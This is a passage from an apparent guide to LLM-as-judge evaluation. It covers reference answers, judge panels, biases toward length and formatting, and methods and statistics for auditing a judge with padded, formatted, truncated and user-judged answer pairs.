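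Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that led to wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weaknesses of the answer it chose. So these judges often identified the problem but gave it too little weight. A prompt that asks for reasoning should also specify which failures decide the verdict.

### Reference answers and panels of judges

A reference answer gives the judge something to check against. For the butter question, a reference of 227 grams would help the judge catch the answer that confused weight with fluid ounces. A reference helps less with the email to the landlord, because a good email can look nothing like the reference, and a judge might penalise it for being different.

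The judge can write the reference itself, but then it may repeat its own mistake. Zeng and colleagues got a small improvement with GPT-4 by adding both criteria and a self-written reference answer, so we can't tell how much the reference contributed. For factual requests, a reference that a person has checked is safer.

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But if all three favour headings, the majority will too. Four of Soumik's five judges clearly favoured headings, so a panel of those four would probably keep the bias.

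Shi and colleagues' judges largely agreed on more than half of the MT-Bench pairs. Zarei and colleagues' judges showed only fair to moderate agreement on individual pairs, despite producing similar overall rankings of the models. A panel's disagreements can show where human judgment is most useful. *DIAL* (2026) builds on this idea by correcting several AI judges for position bias, then calibrating them with a limited number of human comparisons.

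### How to audit a judge

Before relying on a judge, an evaluator can test it on pairs where they already know what a good judge would do. The test should use the judge's final prompt and requests that resemble those it will handle in practice.

One set should contain padded pairs, in which the longer answer repeats or rewords the shorter one. The judge is correct if it calls a tie or chooses the shorter answer, but if the user asked for brevity, it should choose the shorter answer. A program should confirm that the padded answer is longer, and a person should check that it adds nothing useful.

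Another set should pair answers with the same text, one with headings, lists and bold and one without. There may be no single correct verdict for these pairs, so the evaluator needs to know how often readers prefer each version when they see it as displayed on screen. If 55% of readers choose the formatted answer and the judge chooses it 90% of the time, the judge gives formatting too much weight.

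Truncated pairs test for the opposite mistake. The evaluator removes something the user needs from one copy of an answer, so the judge should prefer the longer copy. A harder test removes only one important passage, such as the warning about apixaban.

The table shows why an evaluator needs several tests. It applies when every pair appears in both orders and a tie is acceptable for padded pairs.

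| A judge that always chooses | Passes padded pairs | Passes truncated pairs | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The shorter answer | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A tie | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The first answer | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The last set should contain real pairs judged by the users who made the requests, because artificial pairs can reveal a bias but can't show whether the judge understands what people want. The evaluator should ask these users for the reasons behind their choices but check the facts separately, because users, like the judge, can be swayed by length and miss errors.

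An overall agreement rate can hide a judge's bias toward longer answers. Suppose the judge agrees with users 85% of the time when they chose the longer answer but 55% of the time when they chose the shorter one. If the two groups are equally large, the overall rate is 70%, which doesn't show that the judge favours length more than the users do.

Repeating some pairs in the same order shows how often the judge's verdict changes even when the input doesn't, which gives a baseline for interpreting order swaps. Separating bias from plain error also helps. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* does this by measuring bias only on pairs that the judge got right before the researchers altered them. If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and padding the worse answer makes it choose wrongly in 20 of those 80, the measured rate of bias is 25%.

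Small audits can detect only large biases. With 50 independent pairs and no ties, a judge with no preference could choose the formatted answer about 36 to 64% of the time by chance. With 400 pairs, the range narrows to about 45 to 55%. An evaluator who changes the prompt after seeing the results should repeat the audit on new pairs, because the revised prompt may fix only the mistakes found in the old ones.
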